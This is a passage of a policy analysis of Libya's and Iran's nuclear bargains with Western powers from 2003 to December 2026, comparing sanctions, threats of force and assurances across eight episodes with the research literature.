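Libya could use this relief more easily than Iran could later use its own. The United States lifted its embargo on Libya, so American companies and banks could return, and European banks had little reason to fear handling dollar payments for Libya. In January 2005, American companies won 11 of the 15 areas Libya offered for oil exploration.

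The political rewards took longer. Libya stayed on the terrorism list for two and a half years after its announcement, partly because American officials were investigating a Libyan plot to kill Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Libya's leaders came to think they had received too little in return. In November 2009 they stopped a Russian aircraft from collecting the last of their highly enriched uranium, about five kilograms in spent reactor fuel. According to leaked American diplomatic cables, Seif al-Islam Qaddafi complained to the US ambassador that Libya had not received what it expected. Libya let the uranium leave a month later.

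Libya did not fully keep its own promises either. It had destroyed only about half of its declared mustard agent when the revolt against Qaddafi began in February 2011. That November the new government found and declared several hundred mustard-filled artillery shells that Qaddafi had hidden from inspectors. Libya's nuclear record was much better. Burns writes in his memoir that Qaddafi kept "to his part of our deal on terrorism and the nuclear issue".

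Bush and Blair wanted other governments to notice how well Libya was doing. Tobey told Pauly that the two leaders discussed this at Camp David and hoped to show others "that Libya's was a good path to follow". They therefore had a reason beyond Libya itself to keep their promises, though their successors might not share it.

### The intervention of 2011

Britain, unlike the United States, put a promise about force in writing. In the "Joint Letter on Peace and Security" of 26 June 2006, Britain and Libya each pledged not to threaten or use force against the other's territorial integrity or political independence, and to settle their differences by negotiation. The wording closely follows Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which already legally bound both countries, so the letter added a political commitment to an existing legal one.

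Protests against Qaddafi began in February 2011. His forces fired on the crowds, and part of the army changed sides. Qaddafi threatened to hunt his opponents down house by house, and by mid-March his troops were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour and five, including Russia and China, abstained. American, British and French forces began bombing two days later, and NATO soon took command. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit Qaddafi's convoy as he fled the town of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

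Pauly looked for the 2003 bargain in accounts of the White House debate over intervening in Libya and found almost no mention of it. Among the president's senior advisers, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, and Joe Biden opposed intervention, while Hillary Clinton and Susan Rice supported it. None of them seems to have raised the bargain. *The New York Times* later interviewed more than half a dozen people involved and found that nobody had discussed what other countries Washington wanted to disarm would conclude from the decision. The subject came up only when Obama asked the junior staff. In his memoir he recalls that a few of them worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. The discussion then moved on to the democratic uprisings in the region.

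These accounts come mostly from memoirs written after Libya fell into civil war, and the official records are still closed. But an official who had warned about the bargain in 2011 would have had every reason to mention it afterwards, so the lack of any such mention is fairly convincing evidence that no one gave a warning.

Pauly considers the intervention a broken promise. Britain had renounced force in writing, and the United States had led Qaddafi to believe that it would leave him alone if he disarmed. As far as anyone in Washington then knew, he had disarmed, and his conduct on weapons did not prompt the attack.

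One can also argue that the bargain never covered the 2011 war. Bush had offered better relations and Blair a positive response, in return for disarmament and an end to terrorism. Neither had offered to protect Qaddafi from Libyans, or to stand by while he killed them. The UN Charter lets the Security Council authorise force, so a British promise that repeated the Charter's words can hardly have ruled out a war the Council approved.

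This defence is stronger for the first days of the bombing than for the seven months that followed. In April 2011 Obama, the British prime minister David Cameron and the French president Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The bombing continued until he fell. In 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated, and that a limited intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change. Qaddafi had asked about this danger in December 2003, and the governments that answered did not say that their answer depended on how he treated his own people.

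### Libya's fate as a warning

Iran and North Korea drew lessons from the attack on Libya within days. In a speech on 21 March 2011, Khamenei said that Qaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment, put it on a ship and handed it to the West, and he invited Iranians to compare Libya's position with their own. The next day a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. After its nuclear test in January 2016, North Korea said that Qaddafi and Saddam Hussein had perished because they gave up their nuclear programmes.

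American officials made the comparison with Libya worse in 2018 by using it as both an offer to North Korea and a threat. That April John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, said that the administration had "the Libya model of 2003, 2004" in mind for North Korea, meaning that it should ship out its programme quickly and completely. North Korea replied that it was not Libya and threatened to pull out of the summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un. Trump then said that Libya was not his model, but he took the phrase to mean Qaddafi's overthrow and warned that something similar would happen if there was no deal. Vice-President Mike Pence repeated the warning. When a North Korean official insulted Pence in return, Trump cancelled the summit, though he and Kim did meet three weeks later.

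It is much harder to show that Libya's fate changed what these governments did. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, before Libya had disarmed, and tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before Libya's uprising. In February 2012, four months after Qaddafi's death, it agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at its main site in return for food aid, though the agreement collapsed within weeks over a rocket launch. A government that wants to keep its nuclear weapons will cite Libya whether or not Libya influenced it. Libya's example may still have made full disarmament harder to argue for inside the North Korean regime, but the records that would show this are not available.

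Iran is a better test, because it had no bomb and was still deciding how far to take its nuclear programme. Pauly calls it "especially puzzling" that Iran made a nuclear bargain so soon after Qaddafi's death. Khamenei authorised talks with Washington in the same year he made his speech about Libya. In 2015 he let the deal go ahead while complaining about America's habit of "backpedaling on its commitments".

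Iran could sign partly because it kept its centrifuges and so did not have to dismantle its program, as Khamenei had mocked Qaddafi for doing. Iran had insisted on enrichment in its talks with the Europeans well before 2011, so Libya's example at most strengthened Iran's existing refusal to dismantle.

### Maximum pressure and Iran's response

After leaving the deal in May 2018, Trump restored the American sanctions in two stages, in August and in November, with the second covering oil, shipping and banking. Mike Pompeo, his secretary of state, listed 12 demands, including that Iran stop all enrichment, stop work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons and stop supporting armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. The administration called its policy "maximum pressure". In May 2019 it ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, and Iran's crude exports fell from above two million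 barrels a day a year earlier to below half a million.

Britain, France and Germany stayed in the deal and tried to preserve its benefits. The EU forbade European companies to comply with the restored American sanctions, but most complied anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States than in Iran. Total abandoned its gas project in Iran in August 2018. The three governments also set up a company called INSTEX to match Iranian imports against exports so that no money had to cross a border. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and closed three years later.

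Iran stayed within the main limits for a year after the American withdrawal and then began to exceed them step by step.

| Date | Iran's step | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds 300 kg of enriched uranium and enriches to 4.5 per cent | Washington ends the last oil exemptions |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow | INSTEX still has not handled a payment |
| January 2020 | Drops all limits on the number of centrifuges | An American drone kills the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani |
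| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 per cent | Attackers kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, former head of the AMAD Plan |
| February 2021 | Stops applying the Additional Protocol | A deadline set by Iran's parliament for sanctions relief passes |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 per cent | Sabotage cuts the power at Natanz |

Iranian officials said that the deal allowed them to reduce their compliance once sanctions had returned, and that they would reverse each step when relief resumed. The early steps fit this account, since Iran announced them in advance and could undo them within weeks. The later steps fit it less well, because Iran gained knowledge it could not unlearn by running advanced centrifuges, and it had no convincing civilian need for uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In the earlier example, a plant that has reached 60 per cent has removed 988 of the 992 atoms it must remove for a weapon.

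In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. It had been about a year while the deal was working. Maximum pressure reduced Iran's income, though exports to China recovered after 2020. But Iran met none of Pompeo's main demands.

### Why the revival talks failed

Biden took office in January 2021 wanting to restore the deal, and talks began in Vienna that April. Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, so the two sides negotiated through European go-betweens. They came close to an agreement in March 2022 and again that August.

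Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal as Trump had. Biden could not give one because, like Obama, he lacked the Senate votes for a treaty. The negotiators discussed weaker substitutes, such as a period in which foreign companies could wind down their contracts if the sanctions returned. Iran also wanted Washington to remove the Revolutionary Guards from its list of terrorist organisations, where Trump had put them in 2019, and the IAEA to close an investigation into traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared.

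The missing guarantee was not the only obstacle. Iran may also have thought it could hold out for more while it sold oil to China. The talks lost their remaining support in Washington that autumn, as Iran suppressed mass protests and supplied Russia with drones for its war in Ukraine.

Iran also lost access to money promised in a smaller deal in 2023, after it had kept its side of the bargain. In September it released five American prisoners, and the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend it on food and medicine. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, American officials agreed with Qatar to block the money, although they had no evidence that Iran had directed the attack.

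### The strikes and snapback of 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and wrote to Khamenei in March, proposing a new agreement and threatening military action if they didn't reach one. American and Iranian negotiators held five rounds of talks from 12 April. That month Netanyahu said he would accept only a Libyan-style agreement in which Americans supervised the destruction of Iran's facilities. American negotiators at first seemed willing to allow some enrichment, but by May they were demanding that Iran end it entirely.

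On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, two days before the sixth round of talks was due, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting stopped on 24 June, after 12 days.

Iran's case differs from Libya's because Iran was not complying with the 2015 limits when it was attacked. Its officials could still point out that it had been negotiating and that a meeting was already arranged. After the attack, Iran restricted the IAEA's access. By the agency's estimate, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the war. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Inspectors have not been able to establish what happened to the uranium.

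Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was by then more than 40 times the deal's limit. The three countries offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, readmitted inspectors to the damaged sites and accounted for its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections might resume, but the Europeans thought the agreement was too vague.

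The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Neither Russia nor China could stop their return, as the designers of snapback had intended.

Iran, Russia and China argued that the Europeans had no right to use it, because Europe had not delivered the promised trade and had kept missile-related sanctions that were due to end in October 2023. The Europeans answered that Iran had been breaking the limits for six years. Both complaints were accurate, but the European one is stronger. The Europeans had tried to keep their side of the deal until well after Iran stopped keeping its own, and their companies had stayed away because of American penalties.

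The practical effect was limited. The restored resolutions again banned enrichment and most arms sales, and the EU reimposed its oil and banking sanctions, but the American sanctions that did most of the damage had been in force since 2018. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored measures. Iran cancelled the Cairo arrangement in November, and inspectors still could not return by the following June, according to Gulf News' *US eases oil curbs as Tehran pledges IAEA access*.

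### The war of 2026 and the June memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed Khamenei. Iran fired on countries across the region that host American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire in April ended nearly 40 days of fighting, but direct talks in Islamabad did not produce a settlement. On 13 April, Trump announced a naval blockade of Iranian ports, according to the Russian magazine Expert.

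In June the United States and Iran agreed on a 14-point memorandum, which took effect on the 18th, and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal. *US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, reproduces the official text, in which both governments undertook "not to initiate any war or any military operation against each other". The United States had refused to give Libya this kind of written pledge in 2003 and had left it out of the 2015 deal with Iran. However, Trump made the pledge in an executive memorandum that the final deal still had to confirm.

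The United States would also lift its blockade within 30 days and let Iran sell oil. According to i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time*, it promised to end all sanctions on a schedule to be agreed, release frozen Iranian funds and draw up a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Iran would use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage through Hormuz, leave its nuclear programme as it was during the talks, and at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision.

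An American official described the arrangement to reporters as "a dial" with which Washington could increase relief as Iran's behaviour improved. Washington could also use it to reduce relief. Under the memorandum, waivers for Iranian oil were to last until sanctions ended, but the Treasury issued one that ran only to 21 August. The two governments disagreed about Iran's frozen assets almost at once. On 22 June Vice-President JD Vance said that none had been released and that Iran would have to spend any released funds on American goods. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that some had already been released. Vance also announced that Iran would readmit inspectors, while an Iranian spokesman said that the two sides had discussed the nuclear issue only briefly.

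The memorandum broke down over the Strait of Hormuz. *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026) explains that Iran read the clause on safe passage as a right to manage the traffic and perhaps to charge tolls after 60 days. The United States said that the strait should be open to everyone without fees, and set up another route along Oman's coast. Iran attacked ships that used it. On 7 July American aircraft began striking Iran, and the Treasury revoked the oil waiver 15 days after issuing it. *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions* (Del Valle and Dymova) reports that Trump called the agreement "over" on 8 July. He restored the blockade on 13 July.

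Each government accused the other of breaking the agreement first. PressTV's *US MoU commitments broken the moment they were spoken* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, blames Washington for restoring sanctions and launching strikes within weeks, but omits the earlier attacks on ships. The agreement gave Iran some part in arranging ship traffic, but it is hard to read that as permission to fire on ships that took another route. Still, the pledge not to use force contained no exception for attacks on third parties' ships, and Washington could have revoked the waiver without bombing. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry said it would now follow a rule of "commitment for commitment".

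### The deadlock in December 2026

In New York in September, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a phased settlement in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and Washington would lift the blockade. Neither wanted to give up its leverage first, according to diplomats and officials quoted in The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Iran was reportedly willing to move its demand for tolls into a side document but not to give up control of the strait. Washington meanwhile imposed new sanctions, including on Iran's remaining commercial airlines.

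The dispute over inspections was also getting worse. Al-Sharif notes in *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course* that the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 8 September to refer Iran to the Security Council. Iran's parliament also took up a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

By early December the blockade had been in force for about 200 days, not counting the break in June and July. Consumer prices in Iran were 85.8 per cent higher in the month to 21 November than a year earlier, and the rial had fallen to three million to the dollar, according to AFP's *‘Break the blockade’*. Inflation had reached 40 per cent before the 2013 interim deal. Bombing has done some of the damage since February, so the comparison overstates the blockade's effect. But Iran is under heavier economic pressure than it was when it last accepted nuclear limits.

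Iran's terms have changed little. AFP reports that Iran has offered to reopen Hormuz within two days if Washington lifts the blockade and the oil sanctions, unfreezes Iranian assets and ends the war on all fronts. Talks on the nuclear programme would come later, and UN inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war was over. Iranian officials also refuse to discuss sending the highly enriched uranium abroad, although Iran sent out most of its low-enriched stock in 2015.

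On 1 December Trump said that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement "in any way, shape, or form". He added that he was not trying to change Iran's leadership but that a change would be fine, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *US-not looking for-agreement with Iran*. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to restart the talks. Expert cites an Associated Press report that Israel had wanted to strike Iran again that week but the White House dissuaded it.

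The fighting at sea has continued. American forces disabled a commercial ship on 26 November as it tried to run the blockade, and an adviser to Iran's supreme leader said Hormuz would stay shut (Reuters, *US disables ship trying to leave Iran*, 2026). A Revolutionary Guards naval official said Iran's response to the blockade could include attacks on American military and civilian interests across the region (Reuters, *Iran will soon carry out plans to counter US blockade*). Trita Parsi, an analyst at the Quincy Institute, told AFP that Iran would probably not try to break the blockade before January, when the Democrats take control of Congress and could cut off money for the war.

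## Which conditions made the difference?

Libya and Iran were under sanctions when they made concessions, but also for most of the years when they refused to. The two successes alone cannot show which conditions mattered, because any condition they shared may also have been present during the refusals. The table therefore compares eight episodes.

The scores are rough judgements. A demand counts as limited if the government could meet it and stay in power. The inducement column covers only new benefits. Relief from existing sanctions counts as assurance, which is the target's reason to believe that complying would end the punishment. The last row stops at June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran.

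| Episode | Economic pain | Threat of force | Limited demand | Inducement | Assurance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya 1992–98 | High | Low | Partly | None | Weak | Keeps its programmes and orders centrifuges |
| Libya 1999–2002 | Medium, easing | Low, then rising | Yes | None | Medium | Hands over the Lockerbie suspects but buys an enrichment plant |
| Libya 2003 | Medium, easing | High | Yes | Vague | Strong | Gives up its programmes |
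| Iran 2003 | Low | High | No | None | None | Suspends enrichment and halts part of its weapons work |
| Iran 2006–08 | Low | Low | Partly | Large | Weak | Installs thousands of centrifuges |
| Iran 2009–11 | Low, rising | Medium | Yes | Small | Weak | Backs out of a fuel swap and keeps enriching |
| Iran 2012–15 | High | High | Yes | Small | Medium | Accepts limits and inspections |
| Iran after 2018 | High | Medium | No | Vague | Weak | Enriches to 60 per cent |

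Economic pain was high in three episodes, but only one of them ended in a nuclear concession. Iran refused the largest inducements, in 2006–08. The columns for force and assurance explain more when read together. Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2012–15 both faced a serious threat and had some assurance, and both accepted terms that inspectors could check. Iran in 2003 faced a serious threat without assurance and stopped only part of its work. Libya in 1999–2002 had some assurance but little to fear at first, and settled the dispute over Lockerbie while buying more centrifuges. In the other four episodes neither was strong, and the government refused. This fits Jentleson and Whytock's view that combining intimidation with reassurance can achieve what neither does alone.

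Force and assurance are only two of the possible explanations. The history of the two countries suggests eight conditions that may have helped:

1. Outsiders can hurt the target's economy.
2. The coalition is wide enough to close off other buyers and suppliers.
3. The demand is limited and leaves the government in place.
4. The government can give up or cap the programme at a bearable cost.
5. The enforcing states can offer a benefit that nobody else can supply.
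6. The assurance comes from someone able to deliver it.
7. Outsiders can check compliance, and the two sides can exchange concessions in stages.
8. A group inside the target state gains from opening up.

The threat of force is a disputed ninth.

*Understanding coercive nuclear reversal dynamics* (Ndzana Ndzana, 2024), a thesis on Iran, Libya and South Africa, uses a shorter list. The enforcing state should understand how the target sees the dispute, make clear and acceptable demands, offer credible incentives and show more resolve than the target. Resolve is the main addition, but it is hard to observe before a dispute ends. If the only evidence that Washington cared more than Libya did is that Libya gave way, resolve can't be used to explain why Libya gave way.

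### Economic pain and other buyers

Iran's record before 2015 supports the idea that the target's economy has to be vulnerable. Iran refused offers while its economy was growing by about 4 per cent a year, then accepted limits after its oil exports had halved. Libya's oilfields also needed foreign investment and equipment that sanctions kept out.

Economic pain may have been necessary for the 2015 deal, but it was not enough. Libya kept its weapons programmes in the 1990s even though its output fell by 30 per cent in a single year. After 2018 Iran lost a larger share of its oil exports than it had before 2013, but it expanded enrichment. Iran also made concessions in 2003 under little new economic pressure.

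Blakely (2010), in *The Libyan Conversion in Three Acts*, asked why, if sanctions made Libya disarm in 2003, the heavier sanctions of 1992–99 had not. He compared the 2003 decision with two earlier changes in Libyan policy, a sharp fall in its military activity abroad in 1987 and its surrender of the Lockerbie suspects in 1999. Qaddafi ruled throughout with much the same official ideology, so neither he nor his ideology can easily explain the changes. Blakely concluded that American pressure worked best when it made an existing problem worse. In 1987, for example, Libya was suffering from low oil prices and a defeat in Chad.

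This is plausible for 1999 and 2003, when Libya's oil industry was ageing and Qaddafi had faced armed opponents at home. The 1987 example is weaker, because the Lockerbie bombing came a year later. If Blakely is right, the timing of a concession depends partly on problems the enforcing states did not cause.

The evidence that a wide coalition made the difference is mixed. Libya withstood American sanctions in the 1980s by selling oil to Europe, while in 2012–15 Iran lost its European buyers and had trouble bringing home its earnings from Asian ones. But the UN sanctions on Libya in 1992–98 also had wide support, at least at first, and did not stop its weapons programmes. Libya gave up the programmes only after the UN had lifted those sanctions, when the United States was almost alone in still sanctioning it.

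After 2018, European companies obeyed American sanctions on Iran even though their own governments opposed them, which shows that fear can partly replace their consent. Fear worked less well on China, which bought more Iranian oil after 2020. A wide coalition also disadvantages the target, since more governments may have to agree before all the sanctions end.

### The size of the demand

Each negotiated settlement in the table left the government in power. Reagan made no progress with Qaddafi while trying to remove him, and the 12 demands that Pompeo made of Iran in 2018 would have changed most of its foreign policy. Jentleson and Whytock see going from policy change to regime change as crossing a crucial threshold. They note that studies of economic sanctions have also found domestic political change harder to obtain than foreign policy change.

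Two episodes count against this condition. Iran made concessions in 2003 although the Bush administration had given it no clear way to avoid becoming the next target. In 2009 the six powers asked only for a fuel swap, and Ahmadinejad backed out after his rivals attacked it. The failed swap suggests that a modest demand does not help much when the penalty for refusing is small. It also shows that a government can be too divided to accept an offer its president wants.

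Whether a demand is limited is a separate question from whether a government can do without the programme. In 2003 Libya accepted a demand that left Qaddafi in power but took away the whole nuclear programme. Libya could do without it because the programme was far from producing a bomb and its supplier was compromised. Iran had much more to lose in 2015, but the deal let it keep 5,060 working centrifuges.

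Iran's refusals in 2006–08 and after 2018 fit this explanation. The earlier demand was that it stop enriching before getting any benefit, and the later one was that it stop altogether. Libya in 1992–98 does not fit. Its programme was even smaller than in 2003, so Qaddafi should have had less to lose by giving it up, yet he kept investing in it. He may have valued the programme for what he hoped it would become. That makes a programme's size a poor measure of V, the term in the earlier formula for the value of what the target has to give up.

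### Benefits and the promise to deliver them

Only the United States could let American oil companies return to Libya and lift the threat of American penalties on foreign banks that dealt with Iran. Both benefits came mainly from removing restrictions the United States had itself imposed. An enforcing state can therefore create an inducement by imposing a restriction and later offering to lift it. This makes the need for a benefit that only the enforcing state can offer hard to separate from the need for a target whose economy outsiders can hurt.

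Iran turned down benefits from the six powers in 2006 and 2008. After 2018 it still needed something only Washington could supply, but it refused again. Even a benefit it could get nowhere else gave Iran little reason to comply when it doubted that it would receive the benefit or keep it.

In both successes, the assurances came from leaders with authority over the sanctions. Bush and Blair could deliver what they promised Qaddafi in 2003, at least while they remained in office, because the president could lift most of the American sanctions that mattered. Obama could also deliver sanctions relief once he had kept Congress from blocking the Iran deal. In the 2021–22 talks, however, Iran wanted a promise about what Biden's successors would do, which Biden could not give.

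Iran is the exception, because it conceded in 2003 without any assurance from Washington. Pauly's theory allows for this, because a severe enough threat can make a government settle for a weak assurance. But if any concession under a severe threat counts as proof that the target saw enough assurance, no such episode could prove the theory wrong.

A simpler explanation is that Iran did not need a promise for everything it did. Halting secret weapons work made it less likely that anyone would discover the work and use it to justify an attack, and Iran gained that protection whether or not Washington kept its word. But when a state lets inspectors in or ships uranium abroad, it gives up something that others can see and may exploit. Assurance may matter most for concessions like these, which are also the ones enforcing states usually want.

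American governments seem to give assurances less thought than threats. Pauly counted both in the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 and found, on average, 13 times as many threats as assurances. Diplomats often give assurances in private, so a count of public documents probably exaggerates the imbalance.

Proceeding in stages and allowing inspections helped in some cases. The UN suspended its sanctions on Libya when the Lockerbie suspects arrived in the Netherlands, and the interim deal of 2013 let Iran and the United States test each other before the full agreement. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges, so neither side had to rely on the other's description of them. By contrast, Iran got no sanctions relief for secretly halting its weapons work in 2003, because it could not ask for credit without admitting to the work.

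Libya in 2003 is a partial exception because it gave up most of its nuclear equipment before the main American sanctions ended, though it had already seen the UN keep its side of the Lockerbie settlement. Iran's suspension of enrichment between 2003 and 2005 is stronger evidence against proceeding in stages. Inspectors could verify the suspension and talks continued throughout, but the Europeans never offered a next step that Iran wanted.

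### Who gains from opening up?

Etel Solingen's edited volume *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2012) looks at who gains and who loses inside the target state from sanctions and inducements. Solingen has long argued that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment have more reason to avoid nuclear weapons than leaders who depend on protected industries and nationalist supporters. Sanctions can therefore backfire if they ruin importers while enriching smugglers and state companies that face no foreign competition.

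Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2012–15 both had influential people who wanted to open the economy. Seif al-Islam Qaddafi and the prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, wanted foreign investment in Libya, and Rouhani won Iran's presidency by promising sanctions relief. Iran refused a deal in 2006–08, when its president was Ahmadinejad, who had campaigned on American hostility toward Iran.

But these groups did not decide the matter alone. Khamenei authorised direct talks with Washington before Rouhani took office. Rouhani then remained president until August 2021, so the same group was still in government when Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. The American withdrawal had discredited his promise that concessions would bring prosperity, and a conservative, Ebrahim Raisi, succeeded him. A domestic group with an interest in trade can argue for a bargain, but it can keep winning that argument only if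 the enforcing states keep their promises.

### Was the threat of force necessary?

In the table, a high threat of force matches nuclear concessions better than any other condition does. All three episodes with a high threat ended in one, and none of the others did. This is evidence against the view that diplomacy alone persuaded Libya and Iran.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Libya and Iran both felt threatened in 2003 because the United States had invaded Iraq, so those two episodes are closer to one observation than two. The scores are also debatable. Someone who gave more weight to the killing of Qassem Soleimani in January 2020 could score the threat to Iran after 2018 as high, and the match would disappear.

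Attacks have a worse record than threats. After the American air strikes of 1986, Qaddafi began to describe nuclear weapons as a defence. Iran restricted inspections after the attacks of June 2025. In the memorandum of June 2026 it agreed to dilute its enriched uranium, but Washington had also offered large benefits and a written pledge not to attack, and the agreement collapsed within weeks. After an air strike, compliance can protect a government only from further strikes, and the government has to trust the state that has just attacked it not to attack again.

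The threat of force probably helped bring Libya and Iran into negotiations and made delay more dangerous. But it does not explain why Libya surrendered the Lockerbie suspects in 1999, before the threat had grown, or why Iran stopped only part of its work in 2003 but accepted close inspection 12 years later. Still, neither country made a full nuclear concession without facing a serious threat of force, so we cannot rule out from these cases that the threat was necessary.

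### Why eight episodes cannot settle the question

Nine conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 512 ways, and eight episodes cover at most eight. Several conditions also changed together. Between 2011 and 2013 Iran suffered heavier sanctions, faced a more specific American threat, received a better offer on enrichment and elected a new president. No comparison within Iran can show what would have happened if only one of these had changed.

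The episodes also influenced one another. Iran's leaders remembered the failed talks of 2003–05 when they bargained in 2013, and they remembered the American withdrawal from the deal when Biden tried to revive it. Libya and Iran both export oil, and in both countries one man had the final say. The same conditions might have different effects in a democracy, or in a country whose economy depends on manufacturing.

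Hindsight may also bias the scores, because everyone who assigns them knows that Libya agreed to disarm in 2003 and may judge the assurances it received to be stronger than they seemed to Libyan leaders at the time. Much of the evidence comes from American and British officials with their own methods to defend, and gaps in the Libyan evidence are now hard to fill. Ndzana Ndzana held no interviews for the thesis's chapter on Libya because many of the people involved had died or were too old to answer questions.

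### What larger studies add

One way around these problems is to study more cases. Pauly cites several counts of American threats, nuclear and otherwise, which put their success rate at 18, 29 or 31 per cent. Jentleson and Whytock cite a similar figure of 32 per cent, which Robert Art and Patrick Cronin calculated from two collections of case studies. Even when the threatening state was stronger, threats meant to change a target's behaviour succeeded only 36 per cent of the time. Pauly also counts at least 21 cases in which states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

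These figures show that threats usually fail, but threats may still be useful. If only 10 per cent of targets would have changed course without a threat, a 30 per cent success rate would be a considerable achievement. The counts of successes do not include an estimate of how many targets would have changed course anyway.

*The Right Tool for the Job*, a working paper by Petrovics (2021), compares years with and without each policy. Each observation is one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. A roll-back is any reduction, however small, in the country's facilities for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and an expansion is any increase. A nuclear cooperation agreement is a formal commitment to help with peaceful nuclear energy.

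| Policy towards the country | Country-years | Roll-back (%) | Expansion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 208 | 6.25 | 16.35 |
| No nuclear sanctions | 668 | 9.13 | 14.37 |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | 401 | 12.22 | 15.46 |
| No such agreement | 553 | 5.06 | 14.10 |
| Explicit military threat | 26 | 7.69 | 23.08 |
| No such threat | 928 | 8.08 | 14.44 |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and that coercion often makes matters worse. The figures for sanctions only weakly support this. There were 13 roll-backs in the 208 country-years with nuclear sanctions, compared with the 19 expected at the rate for other years, and the difference could easily be chance. In the paper's regression, which controls for other policies and the historical period, sanctions have a slightly positive but statistically insignificant association with roll-back. The figure for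 expansion under military threat is based on only six cases.

The result for cooperation agreements is stronger. In the regression, they are associated with odds of roll-back about 1.8 times as high, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. One-off foreign aid shows no such benefit, which is consistent with the idea that a target values a lasting relationship more than a payment. Clashes in which another state used or threatened force are associated with higher odds of both expansion and roll-back. The association with roll-back is larger, though that may be partly because bombs destroyed some facilities.

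A roll-back in these data does not always mean that a government gave in to pressure. When Britain closes an old plant, for example, it is not responding to foreign demands. The paper's appendix lists 103 roll-backs, 58 of them in the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China). The comparison in the table covers 77. If those come from the same list, at least 32 took place in these five countries, because only 45 took place elsewhere. Rich countries with large nuclear industries also sign many cooperation agreements, so the agreements may be associated with roll-backs without causing them.

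Petrovics estimates that a cooperative package in 2005 would have raised the odds of an Iranian roll-back by more than 40 per cent. If the starting probability was 8 per cent, roughly the average for all country-years in the table, the package would have raised it only to about 11 per cent.

Reardon's *Nuclear Bargaining* (2010) compared sanctions and inducements more closely, in North Korea, South Korea and Libya. He found that inducements worked in all three countries, while sanctions, in which he includes military threats, worked only in South Korea, an American ally. They led the two adversaries to escalate. He argues that successful inducements work by strengthening people inside the target state who already favour cooperation, so his thesis also supports the importance of domestic groups.

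Three cases are very few, and the verdict on each depends on definitions. Libya mainly received the end of sanctions, so whether an inducement succeeded there depends partly on whether sanctions relief counts as one. North Korea froze plutonium production for eight years under the 1994 agreement, but later built a secret enrichment programme and tested a bomb. South Korea had much more to lose than the other two because it relied on the United States for its defence.

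### States that never start

All these comparisons leave out governments that considered a nuclear programme and decided against it. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have had most of their effect on these governments. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible by writing it into law. Governments that relied on American trade or protection then knew they could lose it by starting a weapons programme, and were less likely to start one. The governments that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose, so American sanctions against them usually failed.

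Suppose 20 governments are considering a nuclear programme and 15 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 12 of the 15. The other three start programmes, as do the five that do not depend on the United States. The United States imposes sanctions on all eight, and two stop. A study of only the sanctioned states would find a success rate of 25 per cent, but the policy would have prevented or ended 14 of the 20 programmes, or 70 per cent. Social scientists call this a selection effect, because whatever determines which cases researchers see also affects the result they find.

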